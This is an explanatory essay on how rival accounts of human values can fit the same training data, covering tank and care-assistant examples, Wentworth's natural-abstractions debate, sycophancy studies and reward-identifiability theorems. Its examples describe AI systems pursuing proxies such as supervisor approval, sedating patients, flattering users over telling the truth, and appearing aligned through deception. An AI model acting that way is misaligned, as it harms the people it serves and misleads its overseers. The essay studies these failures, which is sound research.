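# Choosing between rival accounts of human values that fit the same data

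## What does it mean for rival accounts of human values to fit the same data?

In value learning, an AI system learns what to aim for from evidence about people, rather than following a goal that a programmer wrote. The evidence may be observed behaviour or examples that people have labelled as good or bad. The entry *Value Learning* on the forum LessWrong traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 giving an agent a pool of possible goals instead of a single fixed one. Each goal has a probability based on what the agent has observed so far, and the agent evaluates its options against all the goals.

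The case for value learning starts from how badly handwritten goals can turn out. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Writing a rule that recognises a cat in a video is also close to impossible, but programs can learn to do it from examples. Soares asks whether they could learn values the same way. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, sees reason to hope so because machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses down to the correct one.

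The narrowing can stop early, though, leaving several hypotheses that fit every example but imply different next actions. A training pair is one example given to the learner, either a situation with a human label for how good it is or two options with a human label for which is better. A value hypothesis is a rule for scoring outcomes that the learner could take to be what people value. It is usually expressed mathematically as a reward function, which gives a number to each state, step or answer. The intended hypothesis is the one the designers meant the training pairs to convey, and a rival hypothesis is any other that fits the same pairs. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

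Parents face the same problem. In a published conversation between two writers on AI risk, Alexander and Yudkowsky, Alexander retells a story from psychology in which parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Parents can only punish thefts they find out about, so both rules fit every punishment equally well. The rules lead to different behavior once the child has a chance to steal unseen. Alexander thinks most people end up with at least some real aversion to stealing, while a few, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid being caught.

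The term "underdetermination" comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping example. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I know that you did not buy six oranges, but I cannot tell whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination may be transient, holding only for the present evidence, or permanent, holding for all possible evidence. For a time, Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun at the centre, both seemed able to account for the recorded motions of the planets. The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* adds the condition that the theories must really conflict. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do not conflict, even though the numbers differ.

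A rival account of human values matters when acting on it would lead to a different choice in some situation, perhaps one that nobody has yet met. Doubling every number in a reward function does not create such a rival, because the new function ranks all outcomes exactly as before and a system maximising it would choose the same things.

### The tank parable

People who teach machine learning have long told a cautionary tale about this. An army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph the woods without tanks on one day and with tanks on another. The trained network sorts the photographs almost perfectly, including a batch held back for testing. But it fails on new photographs. One day had been sunny and the other overcast, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim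 ones.

The tank incident probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds that almost every detail varies, including the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. Soares cites the 1992 version, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but puts the tanks under cloud where they had them in sunshine. The essay's best guess is that the story began with a remark the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered making at a talk in the 1960s. He suggested that a network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

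The essay also doubts that a modern image network would fail in quite this way, since engineers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and the networks are built to favour edges and shapes. Real failures tend to be milder. The essay cites a test by Torralba and Efros (2011) in which a classifier trained to recognise cars in one image collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when tested on another, a serious loss but far from total failure.

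So the story is poor evidence about how often learners go wrong, but it shows clearly how they can. The rules "contains a tank" and "is a dim picture" both fit every photograph from those two days. The held-back photographs came from the same two days, so a perfect score on them did nothing to separate the rules. A single picture of a tank in different weather would have separated them, so the underdetermination was transient in the encyclopedia's terms, and easy to resolve for anyone who had thought of the weather.

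### Happy-looking shapes

Soares applies the tank parable to values. Suppose the training set contains correctly labelled cases of happy people, rated highly, and of pointless suffering, rated poorly. The designers mean that the happiness of people matters. A rival hypothesis, that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value, fits the same labels. Soares suggests that it may be the simplest generalisation, which would favour it in a learner that prefers simple rules. A powerful system acting on it might manufacture animatronics, mechanical figures that imitate happy people. The designers left such figures out of the training set because it never occurred to them that the learner would need to be told the difference. Soares wonders how many other "too obvious" insights designers would omit for the same reason, and proposes that a learner should detect these gaps and ask its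 operators about them.

Even if mechanical figures are unusual, a learner needs more than good judgement about ordinary ones, because a system searching for the best possible outcome does not stay among ordinary cases. Soares shows this with an earlier proposal by Bill Hibbard (2001), who suggested training a simple recogniser of positive emotion on faces, voices and body language, and then building a system to bring about as many recognised emotions as it could. Each possible outcome can be treated as a point in a space with three axes: how many human-shaped objects display positive emotion, how large the average one is, and how much moral worth it has. Nearly all human experience sits in one small region of that space, where the objects are about two metres tall and are people. The highest counts lie elsewhere, because small figures allow more of them, and the smallest thing that can imitate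 a smile has little moral worth. Hibbard's goal does not specify size or worth, so a system pursuing it leaves the region that the examples came from.

This is called distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those in use. It can have an outside cause, such as a change in the weather, but in Hibbard's case the system itself causes it. Patches do not help much either. If the designers require real humans, the system can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch blocks one way of raising the count, but raising the count remains the goal. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares argues that testing has a similar weakness, because a dimension of value that the designers forgot to include in the training set is likely to be missing from their tests too.

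This thought experiment shows that a learner can fit correctly labelled data perfectly and still end up with a disastrous aim. It gives no estimate of how likely a real learner is to do so.

### The care assistant

In a smaller, invented case, designers train a program to help care for hospital patients. They give it pairs of outcomes and label one outcome in each pair as better. Three features describe an outcome: whether the patient is well (*w*), whether the patient says they are satisfied (*s*), and whether the supervisor approves (*a*). Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The intended hypothesis is "maximise welfare".

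The three features vary together in every training pair. Patients who get their pain relief on time are better off, say they are, and please the supervisor.

| Training pair | Better outcome (*w*, *s*, *a*) | Worse outcome (*w*, *s*, *a*) | Choice under "maximise welfare" | Choice under "maximise stated satisfaction" | Choice under "maximise approval" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief on time, or two hours late | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | on time | on time | on time |
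| Infected wound cleaned, or left alone | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | cleaned | cleaned | cleaned |
| Meal within reach, or across the room | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | within reach | within reach | within reach |
| Agreement with the labels | | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These three are far from the only rules that fit. Take any reward function of the form

*R* = α*w* + β*s* + γ*a*,

where α, β and γ are the weights on welfare, stated satisfaction and approval. In each training pair the better outcome scores α + β + γ and the worse one scores 0, so the function matches all the labels whenever α + β + γ is greater than zero. Researchers call the collection of all reward functions that remain consistent with the data the feasible set, and here it is enormous. It even includes α = −1, β = 1, γ = 1, a rule that counts the patient's health as a cost. Another thousand pairs of the same kind would yield the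 same inequality a thousand times over and remove nothing.

Now a seriously ill patient arrives, and the assistant can either arrange an unpleasant treatment or give a sedative. With the treatment, the patient recovers but complains about it. With the sedative, the patient gets sicker but drowsily reports being content. The supervisor sees only the patients' comments, and so approves of the sedative and disapproves of the treatment. Treatment is then (1, 0, 0) and sedation is (0, 1, 1). Treatment scores higher only if α is greater than β + γ, and the training pairs don't determine whether it is. An assistant that maximises welfare arranges the treatment, while one that maximises either stated satisfaction or approval gives the sedative.

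Maximising approval and maximising stated satisfaction also lead to different actions if the supervisor reads the drug chart, because she will then approve of the treatment and object to the sedative. An assistant that maximises approval now treats the patient, as the designers would want, while one that maximises stated satisfaction still sedates. Someone who saw only this version of the case could easily mistake the approval-seeking assistant for the intended one.

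The perfect correlation is a simplification. Real patients sometimes complain while they recover, and a real training set would contain some pairs in which the features disagree. Such pairs shrink the feasible set. Suppose the designers add the drug-chart version of the case and label treatment as better. The weights must now also satisfy α + γ > β, which rules out "maximise stated satisfaction" but still allows "maximise approval" and many mixtures. How much a messy training set helps therefore depends on which features disagree in it, and designers cannot easily check that for a feature they have not thought of.

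### Two neighbouring problems

A learner can also fail to form any good model of human values. An assistant that could not tell a sick patient from a well one would disagree with the labels, and its designers would see the errors during training. Shah mentions two ways to get a poor result in practice. A system may act on its estimate of human values before the estimate has settled, or the learning process may get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Better training methods and more data of the same kind are sensible responses to these problems, but they would not help with the care assistant above, which makes no errors in training and may understand welfare, satisfaction and approval very well.

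A system can also understand what people value without pursuing it. Soares compares this to humans and natural selection. People know that evolution "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, an assistant might read its designers' notes, explain correctly that they had welfare in mind, and keep giving sedatives because approval drives its choices. Soares concludes that the designers must build the system to pursue human intentions, because being intelligent enough to understand those intentions will not make it pursue them.

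Being unsure what the designers meant is different from being unmoved by it, though a system can be both. Underdetermined training is one way for a system to become unmoved. Because the labels fit approval as well as welfare, the system can adopt approval as its goal, and when it later understands what its designers wanted, nothing makes it act on their wishes. An assistant built to do whatever its designers meant could still be unsure which of the three rules that was, but it would know which to follow if they told it "we meant the patient's welfare". An assistant already committed to approval would learn only a fact about its designers, and perhaps get a better idea of what they would approve of.

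## How can a learned account of human values be correct and still not be the one intended?

The care assistant could end up maximising welfare, stated satisfaction or approval, all of which are real features of a hospital. To predict its patients and supervisor well, it would need an accurate account of all three. The same goes for a system that learns about people in general. Knowing what a man values helps predict what he writes in his diary, tells his doctor and buys on the way home, but so does knowing what he claims to value and what he chooses when he is tired. If he also labels training data, knowing what he rewards helps too. The system's account of each of these would be a computational structure, meaning a pattern inside a learned model that tracks something real.

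These structures can all be correct because each describes something different. Training has to make one of them the system's goal. An assistant that sedates patients to win approval has an accurate account of approval. It may also have an excellent account of welfare but use it only to predict who will still need a bed next week.

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, sets out a detailed argument about this selection in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He asks whether ordinary progress in machine learning could produce a system that pursues human values without any special effort, and describes a route he considers plausible but unlikely. The system first learns to predict unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). People then train it with labels or rewards, and it can draw on what it has already learned.

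### Learning values and pointing to them

A model that simulated every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they say and do. In one sense it would contain all there is to know about their values, just as their bodies do. But nobody could use it to tell a machine what to aim for without first specifying which of the countless patterns among the molecules are the values. Wentworth calls this "pointing to" values, and he thinks it is harder than learning them. Any model that predicts the human world well enough must have values embedded in it somewhere, but better prediction doesn't help anyone find them, since the simulation works equally well whether or not anyone knows where they are.

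Researchers might try to open up a trained network, find the structure that corresponds to human values, and make that structure the goal. Wentworth considers this a reasonable hope, but he warns that nobody knows what type of thing to look for, so researchers might not recognise it if they found it. The care assistant's designers would have this trouble on a small scale. If they searched for a quantity that rises when patients get their pain relief on time, they would find at least three such quantities.

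### Natural abstractions

Looking for trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation would seem as hopeless as looking for human values, because the simulation contains both without marking them out. Real neural networks are much easier to search. In many networks trained only to predict, the concept "tree" corresponds to something simple, such as the activity of one artificial neuron or a particular direction in the combined activity of a few. Networks with different designs and training data give similar results, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees rather than in the networks.

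His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. An abstraction, in his sense, summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no predictable difference a mile away, because the jostling of the air in between erases its effects. It still matters at that distance that the thing is a tree, with roots, leaves and a certain height. A concept is a natural abstraction if it captures everything relevant at a distance and does not depend much on how one defines "distance". Neither a network with limited computing power nor a human brain can track every molecule, so such summaries are useful to both.

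One reviewer of the post illustrates how this would help with labels. Suppose that a stranger who doesn't speak your language points to one power outlet and then to another. You will conclude that the stranger means power outlets rather than "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", though both concepts fit the two examples. The reviewer thinks that this convergence comes partly from the learner, since brains and networks both favour patterns that recur and that stay together in space and time. Another reviewer says that if values are short to describe using the concepts a system already has, the system needs fewer labels to learn them than it would starting from raw observations. It still needs some labels, though, and some assumption about how they relate to the values.

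It is less clear whether human values are a natural abstraction, as trees are. Evolution assembled them from rules of thumb that happened to help people reproduce, so they may seem too haphazard to qualify, but Wentworth answers that evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly. He is confident that "human" is a natural abstraction, and he expects values to be part of that concept in roughly the way that branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. In 2020 he estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Much of his remaining doubt was about natural abstractions themselves, which he did not claim to understand fully.

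### Good data, but not too good

A simple representation of values is no use until something makes it the goal, and in the second stage the labels do this. Wentworth points out that any record of what people want is at best a proxy that tracks their values imperfectly. The hospital supervisor labels what she sees and hears, so her labels follow her approval. If approval and welfare differ anywhere in the training pairs, "maximise approval" fits every label, while the intended hypothesis gets some of them wrong.

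Wentworth suggests that bad data might avoid this problem. If the labels are noisy enough, real values fit them about as well as the labelling process does. Values then need some other advantage, and the first stage may have supplied one. If the system already has a simple representation of values, it can score well by using that, without ever modelling how the labels were produced. It would be using a model of values "as a proxy for our proxy". The labels have to be good enough to show that values are relevant, but too noisy to reveal the process behind them. Wentworth calls this range of label quality a window and acknowledges that it may not exist.

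An extension of the hospital example shows what the window could look like. Suppose that approval and welfare favour different options in 2% of the training pairs. The labels follow the supervisor's approval, except that she presses the wrong button at random with probability *q*. Only the pairs in which approval and welfare disagree carry any evidence between them. Measure evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A disagreeing pair then favours approval by an average of

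(1 − 2*q*) × log₂((1 − *q*)/*q*) bits.

Suppose the learner initially favours welfare over approval by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, because welfare is simpler to express with the concepts the learner already has. It also considers an irrelevant rule, "choose the option listed first", which it initially favours as much as welfare and which agrees with the other two half the time.

| Training pairs | Wrong button (*q*) | Evidence for approval over welfare | Evidence for welfare over "listed first" | Rule that ends up ahead |
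|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 51 bits | about 1,200 bits | approval |
| 1,000 | 40% | 2.3 bits | 56 bits | welfare |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.02 bits | 0.6 bits | welfare, barely ahead of "listed first" |
| 100,000 | 40% | 234 bits | about 5,600 bits | approval |

With 1,000 pairs and a 40% error rate, the learner is inside the window. The labels easily rule out "listed first" but do not overcome welfare's head start over approval. At 10% the labels are too clean, and at 49% they are too noisy for the learner to learn much from them. The last row is a problem for the plan, because it has the same error rate as the second row but a hundred times as many labels, which is enough for approval to win. So the designers need labels that are scarce as well as noisy. The noise also has to be random. If the supervisor consistently overlooks sedated patients, the errors follow the very pattern that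 distinguishes approval from welfare.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumed 10-bit head start. If the learner has an equally simple representation of approval, the head start disappears and approval comes out ahead in every row, though only slightly in the third.

Wentworth did not expect a typical training objective to fall in the window. He thought most would be so poor that even a little data would separate them from real values. Developers might still find a good one by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want, but this would also keep systems that only seem to. He most expected failure through deception, including deception that no system intends. Given a simple representation of values, he put the chance of success at 10 to 20%. Combined with his 70% chance of such a representation, that gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%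 in the short term. For the long term he guessed perhaps half of that. He made these guesses in 2020, with no experiment to support them. He added that even if the plan worked, nobody could be sure that it had.

### What people say they value

A commenter on the post disputed the head start. The commenter argued that a system that is extremely good at prediction and has a concept of human values will probably also have several concepts of what people say about those values, one for each group that talks about them differently. Because labels record what people say, these concepts will match the labels better than the concept of values does, and having several makes it more likely that one of them will match best.

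Wentworth, who evidently wrote the reply in the thread, agreed with all this. He said it was exactly why he expected the plan to fail even if he was right about natural abstractions, and he confirmed that his figure of 10 to 20% basically came from this objection. Lowering his estimate because of it would therefore count it twice. Someone else in the thread asked whether researchers could temporarily remove the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to identify than values, so that values would be the best remaining fit, but thought this probably wouldn't work.

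Another commenter worried that human values might correlate in the training data with quantities unrelated to talk, such as the amount of dopamine in people's brains, the curve of their lips, the number of times someone presses the reward button, and the money in their bank accounts. A system that learned a "values" signal from such data would have narrowed it down only to this cluster. If the system then maximized the signal, the commenter expected something like a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces, much the same outcome as that of Hibbard's proposal. Varied data would rule out some candidates, such as money, because rich people are sometimes miserable, but it would not rule out the ones that nobody thought to test.

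The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes in more mechanical detail how an intended rule competes with a rule about people's opinions. Its example is a chatbot with three parts. One proposes a reply, and another predicts how the user will respond. The third, the critic, reads the predictor's internal processing and learns to estimate how much reward the human evaluator will give. The chatbot sends the replies that the critic rates highly, so whatever the critic has learned to rate highly is in effect the chatbot's goal, which the designers hope is honesty.

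To reward honesty, the critic needs a comparison between the proposed reply and what the system itself represents as true. The predicting part probably makes that comparison already, because users object to statements they can see are false. So honesty is easy to learn, and at first it predicts reward well. But the predicting part also tracks what the user believes and probably compares the reply with that too. The rule "say what the user believes" is about as simple as honesty and predicts reward better. When a false statement goes unnoticed, the honesty rule predicts a low reward, but the evaluator gives a high one. When the user wrongly thinks a true statement is false, the honesty rule predicts a high reward, but the evaluator gives a low one. In both cases training weakens the honesty rule, and the other rule may replace it before it has fully formed.

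According to the essay, "do what the human wants" fares even worse. If it means what the person would want after learning all the consequences, it is harder to compute than whether the person will like the reply, and it predicts the reward less well. The essay also raises the possibility that the critic might learn neither rule, but a messy collection of patterns that happens to predict reward and matches no human concept.

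All of this happens in a toy model, and current language models work differently, according to the essay. They have no separate critic trained from scratch. They first learn from human writing, and according to the essay this probably contributes a good deal to their being mostly nice. How far that start protects them is uncertain, and more training on rewards may wear the protection away.

Behavioural evidence suggests that human feedback pushes language models in the direction the toy model predicts. Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning that a model shifts its answers towards what the user believes or would like to hear. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evaluations in which both people and reward models sometimes preferred polished, agreeable answers to correct ones. Reward models are programs that learn to predict human preferences and then stand in for people during training.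 The paper also cites tests in which sycophancy could increase with model size and with further training on human feedback. It notes that agreeable answers pass the usual checks for helpfulness because they look cooperative and kind. In terms of the hospital example, these checks contain too few cases in which approval and welfare differ.

Training aimed at something else can also make a model sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models tuned to sound warmer did worse than the originals by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts, and by 11.0 points on prompts that included one of the user's beliefs.

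That may be a general risk, because many ordinary values overlap with pleasing people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scores 3,307 values that earlier researchers had observed in real conversations with AI systems. Each score reflects how likely the value would be to produce sycophancy if an AI judge gave it too much weight when rewarding another model. Fifteen values, such as "unquestioning compliance", got the top score of 5. Helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, scored 4, while intellectual honesty scored 1. The scores are theoretical judgements made without training a model, but they suggest that a designer who asks for helpfulness is asking for something close to the rival.

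These results describe models' behaviour, which several different internal structures could produce. A flattering model might represent the truth and the user's beliefs separately, and act on the user's beliefs. It might fail to distinguish the two. Or it might imitate the many agreeable people in its training text without aiming at approval. Only the first kind of model contains the correct account its designers wanted in a usable form.

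### Are values themselves a natural abstraction?

The reviewer who discussed power outlets also asked what "human values" refers to. It could mean the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection, or human values as people ordinarily use the phrase. He doubted that the first is a natural abstraction, since he would not recognise it even after ten examples. A system that has read enough human writing will certainly have a concept of the second, and researchers would hardly need labels to find it, since they could give the system the words and see which parts of the network respond. But the ordinary usage is contradictory, and a machine that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would probably produce a lot of showy virtue and little good. The reviewer agreed that a future system's motives could draw on abstract concepts such as human flourishing,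 but considered a 10% chance of success much too high.

In reply, Wentworth narrowed his claim. He was fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things like trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He wrote that nearly everyone he had talked to had missed this distinction. Their mistake was understandable, because the 70% in the original post was for a simple representation of human values, and the post described values as a component of the natural abstraction "human".

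The two positions can still be compatible. Wentworth explained that his plan only needs values to take little extra effort to specify once a system has learned many natural abstractions. A recipe for onion soup is not a basic feature of the world, but it is short for anyone who knows what onions, butter and stock are. A description of values might be short in the same way, given concepts such as "person", "pain" and "friend".

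An account of what pleases the people who write the labels could use the same concepts as an account of human values and be just as short. If only those concepts are natural, and not the values built from them, then natural abstractions alone give no reason to expect welfare to have a 10-bit advantage over approval.

Another forum member distinguished two senses in which human values might be a natural concept. In the first, any intelligent species would form the concept, as it would form the concept of a sphere. In the second, anyone who deals with humans would form it, as they would form a concept of the human body's shape, which no alien would think of unprompted. The forum member rejected the first claim and thought the second mostly true in the ways that matter, with perhaps a short list of valid versions instead of exactly one. That would be good news for anyone hoping to find human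 values inside a model. But since each version correctly describes something people mean by "values", whoever builds the system still has to choose among them.

### The same values at different levels of detail

In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) looked back at earlier work on a similar plan, in which a system first learns a model of the world without labels. He had concluded that he was on the wrong track. While discussing a different value-learning proposal, by Stuart Armstrong, he raised a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on whose values to learn and trusted every label.

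Suppose a patient wants to stay healthy. One accurate account of her preference uses the general concept "healthy". Another describes it as a wish to keep her organs in their present state. With today's medicine, both accounts describe her behavior correctly and lead to much the same treatments, so records of her choices would hardly distinguish them. Now suppose surgeons learn to replace organs with machines that work better. If she wanted to be healthy, she may be glad to become a cyborg, but if she wanted to preserve her organs, she will refuse.

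Steiner thinks that prediction pushes a system towards the wrong level of description. He believes human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Finer detail tends to give better predictions, so a system that has plenty of computing power and aims only to predict will move towards biology.

A reader of that exchange objected that his values weren't confined to a middle zone, since they included a healthy body and a large population of happy people. The reply was that the level refers to the terms of the description, not its subject. Someone who wants to be healthy cares about a body, but doesn't specify what each part of each cell should do. The reader also pointed out that no two human brains represent the world in the same way, yet travellers manage to learn what foreigners value. Steiner accepted the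 comparison, but added that people who agree about all the everyday cases reach very different conclusions about visions of utopia, or about dilemmas in which they must sacrifice one person to save several. He also thought that many proposals for value learning let the machine see only a snippet of people's behaviour, whereas a traveller can talk to the locals.

A later essay, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, disputes how much trouble the many possible accounts cause. A useful model of the world has to be efficient, which limits the abstractions it is likely to contain. The essay's guess is that the model would contain something like a minimal set of underlying factors from which one could work out the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. It does not claim that the most natural surviving abstraction would be those values themselves,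 so designers would still have to get from the factors to the values.

How long such limits last depends on computing power. Wentworth expected real systems to rely on natural abstractions for the foreseeable future because they would lack the computing power to do without them. In a long argument with another forum member, John Maxwell, he described what might happen once they had enough. With modest resources, a system trained to label photographs of koalas uses the concept "koala". With far more, it can model the whole physical process that leads a person to write "koala" under a photograph, including the person's mistakes. That model predicts the labels better, but it represents the labelling process rather than koalas. Wentworth did not claim to know when systems would reach that point.

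Maxwell proposed that a learner should keep many models that all fit the data, and ask people about the cases where the models give different answers. Wentworth thought this misread the problem, because the labels already fully determine the answer, and that answer is the proxy. Maxwell's remedy suits a learner that has seen too few informative cases, like the care assistant after its three training pairs. Wentworth's objection applies once the training pairs include the supervisor's mistakes, because the intended hypothesis then fits the labels less well than "maximise approval" does, and more labels from the same supervisor will widen the gap.

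## How much can choices and comparisons reveal about values, even with unlimited data?

John Maxwell wanted a learner to ask more questions when several models fit its data. Even if it could ask questions forever, or watch everything a person would ever do, several models might still fit. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, and partly identifiable if the data would only narrow the candidates to a set. For several common kinds of data, researchers have worked out which candidates would remain. The results depend heavily on what the learner assumes about how people's choices arise from their values.

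### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal.

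The person in this setting moves between states, such as "in bed" and "in the garden". Each action leads to a next state with known probabilities, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a course of events is worth

*R*₀ + δ*R*₁ + δ²*R*₂ + …

where *R*₀ is the reward for the first step, *R*₁ for the second, and so on. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the average worth of taking action *a* in state *s* and then carrying on as the person usually does. Her policy is optimal exactly when

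*Q*(*s*, the action she takes) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

for every state *s* and every action *a* open to her. Each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards, like the inequalities on the care assistant's weights, and the feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies them all. It is usually large. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a very simple case: someone who moves from A to B may like B, or may just dislike A.

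One candidate, a reward of zero everywhere, always passes, because every *Q* is then zero and all the inequalities hold. A person who values nothing has no reason to choose one action over another, so anything she does is optimal for her. The same is true if every state earns the same reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of observation and no better method can rule this candidate out. An indifferent person may behave exactly like someone who loves the garden, so a method that always identified the indifferent person correctly would wrongly label the garden lover indifferent.

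The zero reward can be ruled out if the learner assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better action but sometimes slip, more often when the options are close in value. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(*k* × its value), where a higher *k* means fewer slips. Someone who valued nothing would then choose at random, so any regular habit would show that she cares about something. This conclusion comes from the assumption, since the observed behaviour may be exactly the same with or without it.

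### Differences that do no harm

Some of the remaining candidates are different ways of writing the same values. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same number to each would not change how a person behaves in any possible environment. Amin and Singh compare choosing between these versions to choosing between dollars and cents.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to a next state *s*′ as follows:

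new reward = old reward + δΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the garden has a potential of 10, every other state has 0, and δ is 0.9. A patient who walks into the garden now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she leaves at the next step, she loses 10, which is worth 9 when discounted back to the time she walked in, so the two changes cancel. If she stays forever, she loses 1 at every later step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Whatever she does, the changes add up to zero. The new reward function therefore makes the same behaviour optimal as the old one, even though it seems to describe someone who loves arriving in gardens. Ng and others proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

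In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in that use. Ambiguity from potential shaping is therefore harmless for a system that only has to choose actions, but not for a psychologist who wants to know whether the patient loves gardens.

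### When the odds change

Other candidates agree on what to do today and disagree after a small change in the world. Consider a drug that either cures a patient's pain or has no effect, with a probability of one half each. One reward function gives 10 to a cure and 0 to no effect. Another gives 5 to both results, perhaps because the patient values being looked after, whatever comes of it. The drug has the same average value under both:

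½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5.

Physiotherapy is worth 7 under both functions, so a patient with either set of values would choose it. Assuming she is noisily rational does not help tell the functions apart, because the averages are the same, so she would choose wrongly equally often under either.

Then chemists improve the drug so that it works nine times out of ten. The averages become

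0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.

The first function now ranks the drug above physiotherapy, while the second still ranks physiotherapy first. A system that had watched the patient for years and inferred the wrong function would start giving her the wrong treatment, even though it had predicted all her past choices.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S*′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the average the same. They prove that the error it causes can be arbitrarily large. In the drug example, the rewards (123.75, −113.75) also average 5 at even odds, but they average 100 at the new odds. The rewards (−126.25, 136.25) average 5 at even odds and −100 at the new ones. So the patient's old choices put no limit on how good or bad the improved drug might be for her. The theorem covers any data that can be calculated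 from *Q*-values, including the complete policy of a perfectly rational or noisily rational person.

The theorem has two limits. First, it applies only when rewards can depend on the result of an act. If the designers assume that reward depends only on the present state and the act, there is nothing to redistribute, but they also can't represent the patient's preference for a cure over no effect after taking the same drug. Second, the theorem shows only that extreme candidates exist. Few learners would favour 123.75 and −113.75 without a reason, but (5, 5) is at least as simple as (10, 0) and is still harmful.

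### What comparisons can reveal

Developers of language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and the standard way to interpret the pick is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of picking the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two answers. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons alone never reveal whether two answers are both good or both terrible.

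Comparisons are more informative than behaviour in one respect. Someone can ask the patient to compare "took the drug and was cured" with "took the drug and felt no different". If her rewards are 10 and 0, she will pick the cure almost every time. If they are 5 and 5, she will pick it half the time. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited noisy comparisons between any possible stretches of events would determine the rewards for every step that can happen. They would also determine where zero is, because one of the stretches is empty, with nothing happening in it.

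People who never make mistakes reveal less about their values than people who sometimes do. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for one patient, and 0, 2 and 3 for another. If neither makes mistakes, they rank the outcomes identically. But the first would give up the middle outcome for an even gamble between the best and the worst, which averages 1.5, and the second would not. If their choices have Bradley-Terry noise, the first patient chooses the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time and the second does so 88% of the time, so an observer can infer how strongly each prefers it.

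Noisy comparisons reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another only if the noise has the right form. A supervisor who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the gap between the options, would choose the better one 90% of the time. Her labels would reveal her ranking but not the strength of her preferences. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies on the exact structure of the noise as well as on infinite data.

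Their theorems have the following consequences for a system that uses the learned rewards to choose the best policy.

| Unlimited data | Enough to choose well in the same environment? | Enough after the odds change? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfectly rational person | Yes | No |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational person | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of any possible stretches of events | Yes | Yes, unless events become possible that were impossible before |
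| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | Not always | Not always |

The exception in the third row matters for values. Steiner's patient might want to be healthy or might want to keep her own organs, but she lives in a world without mechanical replacements. Comparisons between things that can happen to her now would not determine how she values getting a mechanical organ.

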